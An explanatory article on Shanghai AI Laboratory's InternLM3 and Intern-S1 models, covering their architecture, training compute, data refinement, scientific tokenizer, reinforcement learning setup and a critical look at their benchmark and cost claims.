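# InternLM3 and Intern-S1: Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 open models for reasoning and science

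## What are InternLM3 and Intern-S1, and how are they related?

InternLM3 and Intern-S1 are two artificial intelligence models that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, released in 2025 for anyone to download. InternLM3, released in January, is a small language model that reads and writes text and fits on a single graphics card. Intern-S1, released in July, is about thirty times larger. The laboratory built it for scientific problems, and besides text it accepts images, molecules written as strings of characters, and measurements such as earthquake recordings. Its language component comes from Qwen3, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, so Intern-S1 was not developed from InternLM3 despite the family name.

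### The laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory's models share the name Intern in English and Shusheng (书生, "scholar") in Chinese. InternLM3's official name is Shusheng Puyu 3.0, as given in its launch announcement on ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern Large Models* also lists InternVL, which handles images, and InternLM-Math in the family. Bowen Zhou, a professor at Tsinghua University, leads the team behind the Intern-S line, according to the university's *Intern-S Series* (2025).

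In a technical report, *Intern-S1* (2025), the laboratory explained why it gives its models away. The Intern-S1 Team argued that open models had nearly caught up with the closed ones of OpenAI, Google and others in mathematics and programming, but trailed well behind in the sciences, where training data is scarce. The team wanted a strong open model to narrow that gap and help researchers make advances. The laboratory also benefited from an open model itself, as it could build on Qwen3 only because Alibaba had published it.

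### How such models work

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. The model contains numbers called parameters, which are adjusted during training. It uses them in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate, from the tokens so far, a probability for every possible next token.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The software goes through a huge body of text and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. It is 0.69 if p is one in two and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The software then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Continued pre-training applies the same process to a model that has already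 been trained. A laboratory can use it to add knowledge of chemistry, for example, without first having to teach a network English.

After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning fixes this by training it on example requests paired with good answers, and the "Instruct" in the full name InternLM3-8B-Instruct indicates that the laboratory has done this. Reinforcement learning goes further by having the model write its own answers, scoring them, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring is easy for a sum, which has a right answer, but hard for a conversation, which needs some kind of judge. Intern-S1's training had to combine both kinds of task.

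Many recent models also write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer. The extra tokens take time and computing power, but they help with problems that need several steps. InternLM3 has a normal mode for conversation and a deep thinking mode for hard problems. Intern-S1 reasons at length by default, and users can turn that off with one setting.

#### Mixture of experts

InternLM3 is a conventional network in which every token passes through all 8 billion parameters. Intern-S1 is a mixture of experts: layers of the network contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The Intern-S1-Pro Team gives the arithmetic in *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report on Intern-S1's successor. The router multiplies the token's internal representation, x, by a table of numbers, which yields one score per expert,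 and turns the scores into probabilities. The K experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their results:

y = Σ pᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the sum runs over the K chosen experts, and pᵢ is the probability of expert i, rescaled so that the probabilities of the chosen experts add up to 1.

The word "expert" is a bit misleading. The router chooses experts for each token, so a single chemistry question passes through many different combinations of them. Nobody assigns one expert to chemistry and another to physics; the differences between experts develop during training. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), a news item for lay readers, describes the successor's 512 experts as specialists from various fields, eight of whom are called on when a scientific problem arrives.

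The design reduces computation because Intern-S1 uses only about 28 billion of its 241 billion parameters, or 12%, at a time. It therefore computes roughly as fast as a 28-billion-parameter model. All 241 billion still have to sit in memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token.

#### How much computing training takes

A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations that it takes to train a model:

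compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count.

InternLM3 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²), or about 1.9 × 10²³ operations. For Intern-S1, the laboratory trained Qwen3 further on 5 trillion tokens of text. The calculation for that stage uses 22 billion parameters, because the 28 billion includes a 6-billion-parameter image component that isn't used for text. The result is about 6.6 × 10²³ operations, roughly 3.5 times InternLM3's total, excluding the computation Alibaba had already used to train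 Qwen3.

The rule is rough because it leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text. It also counts only operations, while the financial cost depends on the chips, the electricity and the number of failed runs as well. It is still the simplest way to check InternLM3's headline claim of saving more than 75% in training cost.

### What the laboratory released

| Model | Released | Parameters | Licence |
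|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 15 January 2025 | 8 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Intern-S1 | 26 July 2025 | 241 billion, 28 billion active | Apache 2.0 |
| Intern-S1-mini | 23 August 2025 | 8 billion, plus 0.3 billion for images | Apache 2.0 |

The January date comes from InternLM's online documentation. The laboratory opened Intern-S1's code page, InternLM's *Intern-S1* (2025), on 25 July, around the time of Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. A Chinese-language announcement, Alibaba Cloud's *轻量高效,8B 性能强劲书生科学多模态模型Intern-S1-mini开源*, dates the release of Intern-S1 to 26 July and the mini version to 23 August. Some of the mini version's files went up earlier, as one set in the download list of InternLM's *Intern-S1* is dated 19 August.

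All three models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use the weights commercially, change them and pass them on, as long as they keep the licence notices. According to InternLM3's model card on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, the licence also covers the code for running the model. The European Open Source AI Index, a project that rates how open AI models are in practice, found no training data or training code for Intern-S1-Pro. The laboratory does publish XTuner, the toolkit it used to train Intern-S1. Outsiders can run Intern-S1, study it and train it further, but they can't repeat the original training without the data.

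The downloads themselves differ a good deal in size:

- **InternLM3.** The InternLM download holds the weights, a configuration file, the licence and short programs that tell other software how to assemble the network. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the model needs nearly 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have.
- **Intern-S1.** It comes at two bytes per parameter, in a compressed version at one byte (FP8), and in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own machines. Two bytes for each of 241 billion parameters come to about 480 gigabytes. According to the model card, InternLM's *Intern-S1*, the full version needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, and the FP8 version needs four.
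- **Intern-S1-mini.** The files for InternLM's *Intern-S1-mini* take up 17.1 gigabytes and run on one such chip. Next to the weights are three small extra files for splitting scientific strings into tokens: one for molecules in the SMILES notation, one for biological sequences and one for systematic chemical names.

### Where Intern-S1 came from

Intern-S1 combines a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with InternViT, a 6-billion-parameter image component from the laboratory's InternVL series, for a total of 241 billion parameters. The configuration file that comes with InternLM's *Intern-S1* confirms the use of Qwen3, listing the language model's type as "qwen3_moe". The mini version combines the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a smaller InternViT, so it isn't built on InternLM3 either, although it is nearly the same size.

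The Intern-S1 Team said it started from someone else's model to save computing power and concentrate on science. The team also had to choose which Qwen3 model to start from. Developers often publish both a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and an instruction model, which has also been fine-tuned. The instruction model starts out better at most tasks, but its answers vary less. Reinforcement learning needs variety because it can only reward good behaviour that the model happens to try.

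The team tested the choice on a small model, fine-tuning base and instruction versions, each with and without continued pre-training beforehand. Starting from the instruction model helped only in programming. The team then measured variety as entropy, which rises as a model's choices become less predictable. On a set of mathematics problems, entropy was 0.19 for the base model and 0.15 for the instruction model after continued pre-training. The team thought it could close this gap by adjusting the training settings, and concluded that an instruction model is an acceptable starting point. The evidence for that is fairly thin, because results from a small model may not hold for one with 235 billion parameters.

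InternLM3 supplied data for experiments to choose which collections of example answers to use in fine-tuning Intern-S1, but it supplied none of Intern-S1's weights. *Intern-S1* reports that the team took a proportional sample of InternLM3's fine-tuning data as a core set, then tested new collections by adding them one at a time. For a set of mathematics problems, for instance, the team trained on the core set and the new problems together and checked whether scores on mathematics tests rose. It then combined the collections that passed and tuned their proportions in further experiments.

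Because Intern-S1 is built on Alibaba's Qwen3, a good score in general mathematics or programming may owe a lot to Alibaba. A comparison with Qwen3, rather than with InternLM3, shows what the laboratory added.

Two successors have followed. Intern-S1-Pro, released on 4 February 2026, expands Intern-S1's set of experts to reach a trillion parameters. Intern-S2-Preview is a 2026 series whose main model has 397 billion parameters, according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026). The series' 35-billion-parameter version, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, again continues from an Alibaba model, Qwen3.5.

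### OpenCompass and the scores

Nearly every claim about how good these models are rests on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers, so different models can be compared on the same test. ChemBench, for example, has 2,788 chemistry questions. AIME 2025, from an American mathematics competition for school students, has 30, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 percentage points. Small leads on a test that short mean very little unless the testers run it many times.

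Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated both InternLM3 and Intern-S1 with OpenCompass, an open-source toolkit that gives a model benchmark questions and scores its answers. For Intern-S1, it also used VLMEvalKit, which covers questions with images. The laboratory develops OpenCompass itself and lists it among its tools alongside XTuner.

That does not prove bias. The toolkit and the configuration files for InternLM3's tests are public, so anyone with enough hardware can rerun them. But whoever runs a test makes choices that can change the result, such as how to word the prompt or how long the model may reason before answering. The team allowed Intern-S1 up to 65,536 tokens per answer, the length of a short novel. The laboratory also warns on InternLM3's model card that scores may change between versions of the toolkit, OpenCompass.

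## Did InternLM3 match its rivals at a quarter of the training cost?

In the laboratory's own tests, InternLM3 did about as well as the two open models of similar size it was compared with, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, and often better. Its training run needed only about a quarter as much computation. But that figure doesn't include the work of preparing the training data, which is supposed to be the source of the saving, and the laboratory hasn't published enough for anyone to estimate how much work that took.

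### The arithmetic

According to InternLM's documentation, InternLM3 was trained on only 4 trillion "high-quality" tokens, which made it more than 75% cheaper to train than models of similar size. In the launch announcement on ModelScope, the laboratory said these 4 trillion tokens have the same effect as 18 trillion in mainstream open models. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion.

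If cost depends only on the number of tokens, the saving is 1 − 4/18, or 78%, against Qwen2.5 and 1 − 4/15, or 73%, against Llama 3.1. The compute rule (6 × parameters × tokens) also allows for the size of each model:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | InternLM3's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 | 8 billion | 4 trillion | 1.9 × 10²³ | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 75% |
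| Llama 3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 73% |

The saving against Qwen2.5 shrinks because InternLM3 is the larger model. It is 74.6% before rounding, just under the laboratory's figure, but the parameter counts in model names are also rounded. If Qwen2.5-7B had 7.5 billion parameters, the saving would be 76%. It is fair to describe the saving as about three quarters, but "more than 75%" is slightly generous, at least against Llama.

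Data preparation could change the result much more. Running a finished model over a text takes about a third as many operations as training it on that text. If the laboratory had used an 8-billion-parameter model to check 10 trillion tokens of raw text, that would have taken 1.6 × 10²³ operations, nearly as many as training InternLM3, and the saving against Qwen2.5 would fall from 75% to 53%. This example is hypothetical, because the laboratory hasn't published how much text its models checked or how big those models were. Rivals filter their data too, so their true totals are also higher than those in the table. The laboratory can also reuse the refined data for later models, which spreads the computation across them.

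### How the laboratory refined the data

The announcement on ModelScope describes two methods. The first is automated quality control. The laboratory divided its data into some ten million domains and used AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to inspect each one. The agents examined bad data that had slipped through, worked out what had gone wrong, and adapted the processing to the domain, since a rule that removes junk from web forums might ruin a collection of computer code. People couldn't do this by hand. The final 4 trillion tokens alone would average 400,000 per domain, about the length of six short novels.

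The second method is synthetic data, text that a model generates to train other models. The laboratory used a general model to develop its generation procedure quickly, then trained specialised models on selected data to generate the text. The generation process drew on natural text and used a form of tree search, in which a program tries several continuations at each step and pursues the promising ones. Several kinds of quality check then removed the failed outputs.

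Both methods are plausible, but the announcement doesn't give the proportion of synthetic text in the 4 trillion tokens or include any experiment with one method switched off. It is therefore impossible to tell which mattered more.

### Intelligence quality per token

The laboratory has its own measure of how good training data is, called intelligence quality per token (IQPT) or "thinking density". The technology blogger AIWalker, in *InternLM 3.0*, summarised the definition as follows:

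IQPT = average performance ÷ amount of training data

By this measure, InternLM3's data is more than four times as good as Llama 3.1's. The laboratory's benchmark scores give roughly the same result. On the 14 benchmarks scored from 0 to 100, InternLM3 averages 64.8 and Llama 3.1 averages 52.3. Dividing these averages by the models' 4 trillion and 15 trillion training tokens gives 16.2 and 3.5 points per trillion, a ratio of 4.6. But InternLM3's average is only 1.24 times as high as Llama's, so most of the ratio comes from its smaller token count.

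Performance doesn't rise in proportion to data. A model improves much more over its first trillion training tokens than over its fifteenth, so almost any model looks better on this measure if its developer stops training early.

An experiment from the same laboratory illustrates this. In *Condor*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on about 200,000 synthetic questions and answers, then repeated the training with random samples of them. The model averaged 63.3 on eight chat benchmarks with all the data and 59.7 with 2.5% of it. The small sample's score per example was therefore 38 times higher, although its examples were chosen at random from the same data and so were of the same quality. Fine-tuning exaggerates the effect because the model has already learned a great deal in pre-training, but pre-training also has diminishing returns.

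IQPT also doesn't account for the size of the model or the computation used to produce the data. A better test would be to compare the scores of two identical networks, one trained on 4 trillion tokens of refined data and the other on 4 trillion tokens of ordinary data, but the announcement doesn't include one.

### The benchmark results

The laboratory compared InternLM3 with its two open rivals and with GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI. These are the results in InternLM's documentation, with an asterisk for scores in deep thinking mode:

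| Benchmark | What it tests | InternLM3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | Exam knowledge, in Chinese | 83.1 | 75.8 | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge, in English | 76.6 | 76.8 | 71.8 | 82.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 57.6 | 56.2 | 48.1 | 64.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 37.4 | 33.3 | 24.2 | 42.9 |
| DROP | Reading with some arithmetic | 83.1 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 85.2 |
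| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 91.2 | 85.3 | 76.7 | 89.5 |
| KOR-Bench | Reasoning with unfamiliar rules | 56.4 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 58.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 83.0* | 72.4 | 48.4 | 74.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Harder competition mathematics | 20.0* | 16.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 17.8 | 16.8 | 12.9 | 21.8 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 82.3 | 85.4 | 72.0 | 86.6 |
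| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 79.3 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| RULER | Long texts | 87.9 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 90.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Chat | 51.1 | 30.3 | 25.0 | 50.7 |
| WildBench | Chat | 33.1 | 23.3 | 1.5 | 40.3 |
| MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | Chat over several turns | 8.59 | 8.49 | 8.37 | 8.87 |

InternLM3 leads both open rivals on 13 of the 16 benchmarks. It trails Qwen2.5 on MMLU and HumanEval, and Llama 3.1 on RULER. It beats GPT-4o-mini on five.

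Some of the 13 leads are too small to count for much. The *Condor* paper came out in the same month and also used OpenCompass, but it reports different scores for the same Qwen2.5 model. It lists 89.6 on HumanEval and 35.4 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 85.4 and 33.3 in the table. Its MT-Bench-101 score of 8.60 would put Qwen2.5 slightly ahead of InternLM3. Qwen2.5 scored lower in *Condor* than in the table on MMLU-Pro and WildBench, so the differences look more like changes in test settings than bias. Still, InternLM3's leads on MMLU-Pro, DROP, LiveCodeBench, AIME and MT-Bench-101 are all smaller than the four-point difference between the two HumanEval scores.

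The laboratory also described InternLM3's overall performance as very close to GPT-4o-mini's. Their averages on the 14 benchmarks scored from 0 to 100 are almost the same, at 64.8 and 64.7. But InternLM3 matches GPT-4o-mini only because of its scores on the Chinese exam questions and on the two mathematics tests where it used deep thinking mode. Without those three benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini averages 68.4 and InternLM3 averages 65.5.

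InternLM3 received little outside testing. The blogger 刘聪NLP (2025), in *实测书生系列开源的最新模型-InternLM3-8B*, tried it on a handful of puzzle questions around the time of the release. It correctly identified 9.9 as larger than 9.11, which many models of the time got wrong, and correctly answered a trick question about why the police don't look for criminals in prison. It couldn't reverse the letters of "I love InternLM3", however he phrased the request. He suspected the tokenizer, which splits text into chunks called tokens, so that the model doesn't receive the individual letters directly. A trial like this can help someone decide whether to download the model, but it can't confirm or refute the results in the table.

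### Fine-tuning and the chat scores

InternLM3's biggest lead over Qwen2.5 is on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, where it scores 51.1 to Qwen2.5's 30.3. This lead is weak evidence of what the 4 trillion tokens of pre-training data contributed, because fine-tuning alone can raise chat scores by a large amount.

*Condor* describes how Cao and colleagues had a language model divide broad topics, such as marriage, entertainment and artificial intelligence, into narrower ones. They added trending topics from Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The resulting "World Knowledge Tree" has more than 8,400 topics. A model then wrote questions on these topics at three levels of difficulty, for seven kinds of task such as role-playing and creative writing. It answered each question, listed the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and wrote an improved version.

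Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on the improved answers and compared it with Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Their model scored 44.1 on AlpacaEval, against 34.7 for Alibaba's, and 30.1 on WildBench, against 16.7. On 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, however, their model averaged 70.0 and Alibaba's 70.5. They concluded that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pre-training.

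The knowledge tests are therefore better evidence about InternLM3's pre-training data than the chat tests are. InternLM3 roughly ties with Qwen2.5 on MMLU and MMLU-Pro and leads clearly on CMMLU. This is a good result for a model trained on less than a quarter as many tokens, though less dramatic than its chat scores.

It isn't certain that InternLM3's fine-tuning followed *Condor*. Like *Condor*, the ModelScope announcement mentions a World Knowledge Tree and a set of several hundred thousand instructions. But it describes several agents working together on the answers, whereas *Condor* presents using one model for everything as an advantage. *Condor* tests an internal version of the older InternLM2.5 and never mentions InternLM3. The paper is best read as a description of a closely related method, and it doesn't cover pre-training.

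### The deep thinking mode

The laboratory already had a reasoning model, InternThinker, which could review its reasoning and correct mistakes. According to ModelScope, it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on mathematics competition tests. But the laboratory had to build InternThinker as a separate model. For InternLM3, the laboratory trained a single model on both conversations and long reasoning, according to AIWalker's *How InternLM 3.0 Achieves High Performance*.

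Users switch between the two modes by changing the system prompt, the text placed before the user's first message. The normal prompt, on the model card at Hugging Face, contains the model's name and developer and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The deep thinking prompt is about a page long. It describes the model as an expert mathematician, sets a limit of 8,192 tokens, and lists five stages to follow: understanding the problem, analysing it from several angles, planning, proving each step, and checking the result. The weights are the same in both modes, so the prompt works only because the model has learned to respond to it with long reasoning.

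The prompt is entirely about mathematics, and so are the mode's only two benchmark scores, so it is unclear how well the mode works elsewhere. The laboratory also demonstrated it on other problems, including a maze of arrows that OpenAI's o1 struggled with, according to AIWalker.

InternLM3's lead over Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 is much too large to be luck. It solved 415 of the 500 problems, and Qwen2.5 solved 362. On AIME 2024, InternLM3's score of 20.0 means it solved 6 of 30 problems, against 5 for Qwen2.5, 4 for GPT-4o-mini and 2 for Llama 3.1. Its one-problem lead over Qwen2.5 is well within the normal variation between runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that small reasoning models' AIME 2024 scores vary by about five or six points from run to run. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), a larger model's score ranged from 60 to 80 over repeated runs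 of the same test.

In both comparisons, InternLM3 also used its deep thinking mode, which the rivals lacked. The laboratory didn't publish InternLM3's scores on these tests in normal mode, so the table doesn't show how much the extra thinking helped.

### Was it the first of its kind?

The laboratory claimed that InternLM3 was the first general model to combine deep thinking with ordinary conversation. This is plausible if it means the first general model trained on long reasoning that users could turn on and off, as the best-known reasoning model of the time, OpenAI's o1, was separate from the company's general model, GPT-4o. The claim is harder to defend under a broader definition, because people had been asking ordinary models to "think step by step" for years, and this often improved the answers.

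Other developers soon took up the idea of combining a thinking and a non-thinking mode in one model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, published in May 2025, four months after InternLM3, presents this as a key innovation of Qwen3.

InternLM3 fell behind in reasoning even sooner. A week after its release, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a large reasoning model and six smaller "distilled" models trained on the large model's written solutions. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 on AIME 2024 and 83.9 on MATH-500. It beat InternLM3 on both tests, though only narrowly on MATH-500, with less than a fifth as many parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5 and 92.8.

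Later tests by outsiders confirm the gap. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) reports AIME 2024 scores of 48.8 for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and 73.8 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that DeepSeek started from, scored 10.8. The 38-point gain came from learning from a stronger model's solutions, not from more economical pre-training.

The comparison is a little unfair to InternLM3. DeepSeek's small models specialized in reasoning, while InternLM3 also had to be good at conversation. The 8,192-token limit may also have cut some of InternLM3's solutions short, and the laboratory later allowed Intern-S1 eight times as many tokens.

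### The missing report

Shanghai AI Laboratory appears never to have published a technical report for InternLM3. The model card on Hugging Face still links to the long report for its predecessor, the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) by Zheng Cai and colleagues. That report has chapters on the sources of text and computer code, the training settings, and the stages of pre-training. It also discusses contamination, which happens when benchmark questions end up in the training data, so a model can score well by remembering the answers.

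Contamination is a particular worry with synthetic data. A model that writes practice questions may have been trained on benchmark questions and may reproduce some of them in slightly different words, which a simple search for matching text won't catch. There's no evidence that this happened with InternLM3, but without the data or a report, outsiders can't rule it out.

Rerunning the benchmarks wouldn't settle the cost claim either. To check it, outsiders would need the laboratory's records of computing time for filtering and synthesizing the data as well as for the training run.

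## How was Intern-S1 built to reason about molecules, proteins and measurements?

The Intern-S1 Team wanted open models to catch up in sciences where training data is scarce. Its technical report, *Intern-S1*, plots open models' average score on three general benchmarks against their average on three science benchmarks, two in chemistry and one in materials. Newer models did better on the general tests, but their science scores hardly changed. Experts can't design a separate training method for every small field, so the team looked for methods that would work across many fields.

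### Images and measurements

Qwen3, Intern-S1's language component, represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Any other kind of data must be converted to embeddings before Qwen3 can use it.

Intern-S1 processes images with InternViT-6B, which turns a picture of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 small pieces. The software merges these in groups of four to make 256 visual tokens, and a small network then converts the tokens into Qwen3's format.

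Measurements over time, such as seismic waves, brain recordings and the changing brightness of stars, go through a separate time-series encoder. A seismometer that takes 100 readings a second produces 360,000 numbers an hour, far too many to write out as text, and a graph of them would lose precision. The encoder shortens the signal and then analyzes it for patterns. It accepts signals sampled anywhere from once a day to billions of times a second.

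The team didn't publish a test of this encoder. *Intern-S1-Pro* reports a test of the successor model, which beat four general models on all nine signal-reading tasks, by 1.5 to 70 points. The general models received the signals as text or images. But the laboratory had redesigned the encoder by then, so we can't judge Intern-S1's version from these results.

### The dynamic tokenizer

Intern-S1 takes in molecules and proteins as strings of characters. In SMILES notation, for example, cyclopentane is C1CCCC1. Each C is a carbon atom, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring.

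An ordinary tokenizer keeps frequent combinations of characters together, so a common English word is often a single token. SMILES strings are rare in ordinary text, so the tokenizer splits them into many small pieces. Adjusting the tokenizer to suit molecules would make it less efficient for English.

An ordinary tokenizer also treats a character the same way wherever it appears. The letter C means the base cytosine in a DNA sequence, a carbon atom in SMILES, and the third answer in a multiple-choice exam. A language model can use the surrounding tokens to tell these meanings apart, but it starts from the same embedding each time, and that embedding is biased towards the most frequent meaning.

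Intern-S1's dynamic tokenizer first finds the scientific strings in the input. Users can mark them with tags; otherwise, simple rules and the chemistry toolkit RDKit detect them. The tokenizer splits each kind of string by its own rules and gives it its own embeddings, so the letter C is represented differently when it means carbon than when it means cytosine. It then joins everything into one sequence. Earlier tokenizers that adapted to the text were unreliable because a small change in context could change how they split a word. Scientific strings are easier to recognise, which avoids most of this problem.

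The team measured efficiency in characters per token:

CR = Σ len(s) ÷ Σ len(τ(s))

Here len(s) is the number of characters in a string s, and len(τ(s)) is the number of tokens the tokenizer τ splits it into. Both sums run over all the strings in the test data. In a made-up example, an ordinary tokenizer splits the seven characters of C1CCCC1 into five tokens (C, 1, CC, CC and 1), or 1.4 characters per token. A chemistry tokenizer that splits the same string into three tokens (C1, CCCC and 1) gets about 2.3, which is 67% better.

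On real chemical data, Intern-S1's tokenizer fitted up to 70% more characters into each token than those of Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. At 70%, the same molecules take 41% fewer tokens, which saves computation. This compression isn't evidence that the model understands molecules better. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the separate embeddings, and the team reported no such experiment.

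### Collecting the scientific text

Intern-S1's continued pre-training used 5 trillion tokens of text, over 2.5 trillion of them scientific. Much of the scientific text came from PDFs, and software often garbles equations when extracting text from them. Models that read the page as an image do better, but they are 20 times slower than MinerU, the tool the team ran on every page.

The team therefore counted the equations and symbols in MinerU's output and sent only the most doubtful pages to the slower models. Those pages were 5% of the total from archived libraries and 3% of the total from web PDFs. If MinerU takes one unit of time per page and the slower models take 20, processing 100 library pages this way takes 200 units (100 + 5 × 20), compared with 2,000 using only the slower models. Removing garbled text and repeated pages then cut the library material by about 20%, and a quality filter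 removed half of the web PDFs.

The team judged ordinary web pages a whole site at a time, much as the laboratory had divided InternLM3's data into domains. An AI agent examined a few hundred pages from each site, and the results determined whether all of the site's pages were kept, rewritten or discarded. A sample is usually enough because pages on the same site tend to share faults, such as broken code or leftover menus.

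The team also searched the web for text on six subjects: mathematics, physics, chemistry, life science, earth science and materials science. A strong language model labelled a sample of pages, and the team used the labels to train classifiers small enough to run on every page. According to human evaluators, this raised the share of on-topic text from about 2% to 50%. Half of the selected text was still off topic, so the 2.5 trillion "scientific" tokens may include a good deal that isn't science. The team didn't report how much relevant text the classifiers missed.

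A shorter stage followed, with about 250 billion tokens of text and images. Only 30 billion of these came from scientific image data.

### Keeping the training on course

In the team's small-scale tests, starting from an instruction-tuned model worked better than starting from a base model only for programming. The team suspected that fine-tuning had taught the tested model new programming skills, but in other subjects had only brought out what the base model already knew.

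The team also had to choose a batch size, the amount of text processed before each update to the model's parameters. Small batches worked better early in a test run, but large ones use the hardware more efficiently. The team trained on batches of 66 million tokens for the first 400 billion tokens, then doubled the batch size.

The team also predicted the final loss, which is the −log p penalty averaged over all tokens. It predicted 1.16, and the result was between 1.17 and 1.18. These values correspond to a typical probability of about 31% for the right next token. The accuracy of the prediction suggests that the team had the training well under control, but it is weak evidence of how much chemistry the model learned.

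### Learning from practice problems

For fine-tuning, the team generated several answers to each request and kept the best, a method called best-of-N selection. The criteria included accuracy, fluency and safety. The team called this stage "offline reinforcement learning" because the selection acts as a kind of reward, but acknowledged that it is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

In the next stage, online reinforcement learning, Intern-S1 learned from answers it generated during training. This required many problems that software could mark, and the team took more than 1,000 kinds from InternBootcamp, a collection made at the same laboratory. *InternBootcamp* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes each task as a small program that invents problems, words them as questions and checks the answers. In one example, the model has to make 28 from 8, 43, 65 and 77, and a correct answer is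 77 ÷ (65 − 43) × 8. The program checks whether an answer works instead of comparing it with a stored solution, so it can mark any number of new problems.

Li and colleagues prepared 118 tasks by hand and had DeepSeek-R1 write most of the others. DeepSeek-R1 tended to oversimplify, and 33 of its first 228 programs could produce only a few different problems. Revision reduced this to 14. Li and colleagues then had another model attempt the tasks and rejected those where it scored above 85%, which were probably too easy, or below 3%, which were probably broken. Manual inspection showed that 19% of the remaining tasks were still faulty and 11% were too simple. Further filtering left 704 tasks for their main experiments. Intern-S1's training used more than 1,000, so it may have included some faulty ones.

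The variety seems to help. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 8, 32, 128 or 512 tasks, and its reasoning scores rose with the number of tasks. With 512, it learned three tasks that it had failed to learn on their own. On benchmarks outside the collection, reinforcement learning helped much more after fine-tuning. Alone, it raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's average on nine of these benchmarks only from 42.3 to 43.0. Fine-tuning on worked solutions, mostly DeepSeek-R1's, raised the average to 53.2, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 61.8. This supports the Intern-S1 Team's choice to fine-tune before reinforcement learning.

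But InternBootcamp contains little science. Only 7 of its 118 handmade tasks are in the natural sciences, and most of the others are puzzles, codes and algorithms. The Intern-S1 Team used only a little over 20,000 of its problems, about 20 per task. Intern-S1 probably learned more about reasoning from them than about chemistry or biology.

### Mixture-of-Rewards

The team combined these problems with mathematics, questions about images, instruction following and open-ended conversation. Its Mixture-of-Rewards system gives each answer a single number as a reward, whatever the task.

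For a question with a known answer, rules compare the model's answer with the correct one. These rules can be too strict and might reject "500 millilitres" when the expected answer is "0.5 litres", so the team added CompassVerifier, a small language model that judges whether two answers agree. Each answer is scored as either right or wrong. The team also turned some multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank questions so the model couldn't earn rewards by guessing.

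For open-ended requests, such as a poem or advice, developers often train a reward model on human judgments of which answer is better. These judgments are expensive to collect, and people disagree about them. The Intern-S1 Team used POLAR, a reward model that scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, first trained POLAR to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model. For each prompt p, they took two answers from one model, A₁ and A₂, and one from another, B. POLAR had to give the matching pair a higher score, r. The penalty was:

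−log σ(r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the penalty is 0.69; if the matching pair scores 2 higher, it is 0.13. This stage needs no human labels, so POLAR could train on 3.6 trillion tokens of generated text. In a second stage, people ranked three answers to the same prompt. POLAR then learned to rate the second-best answer as more similar to the best than the worst answer was. This taught it which differences matter to people.

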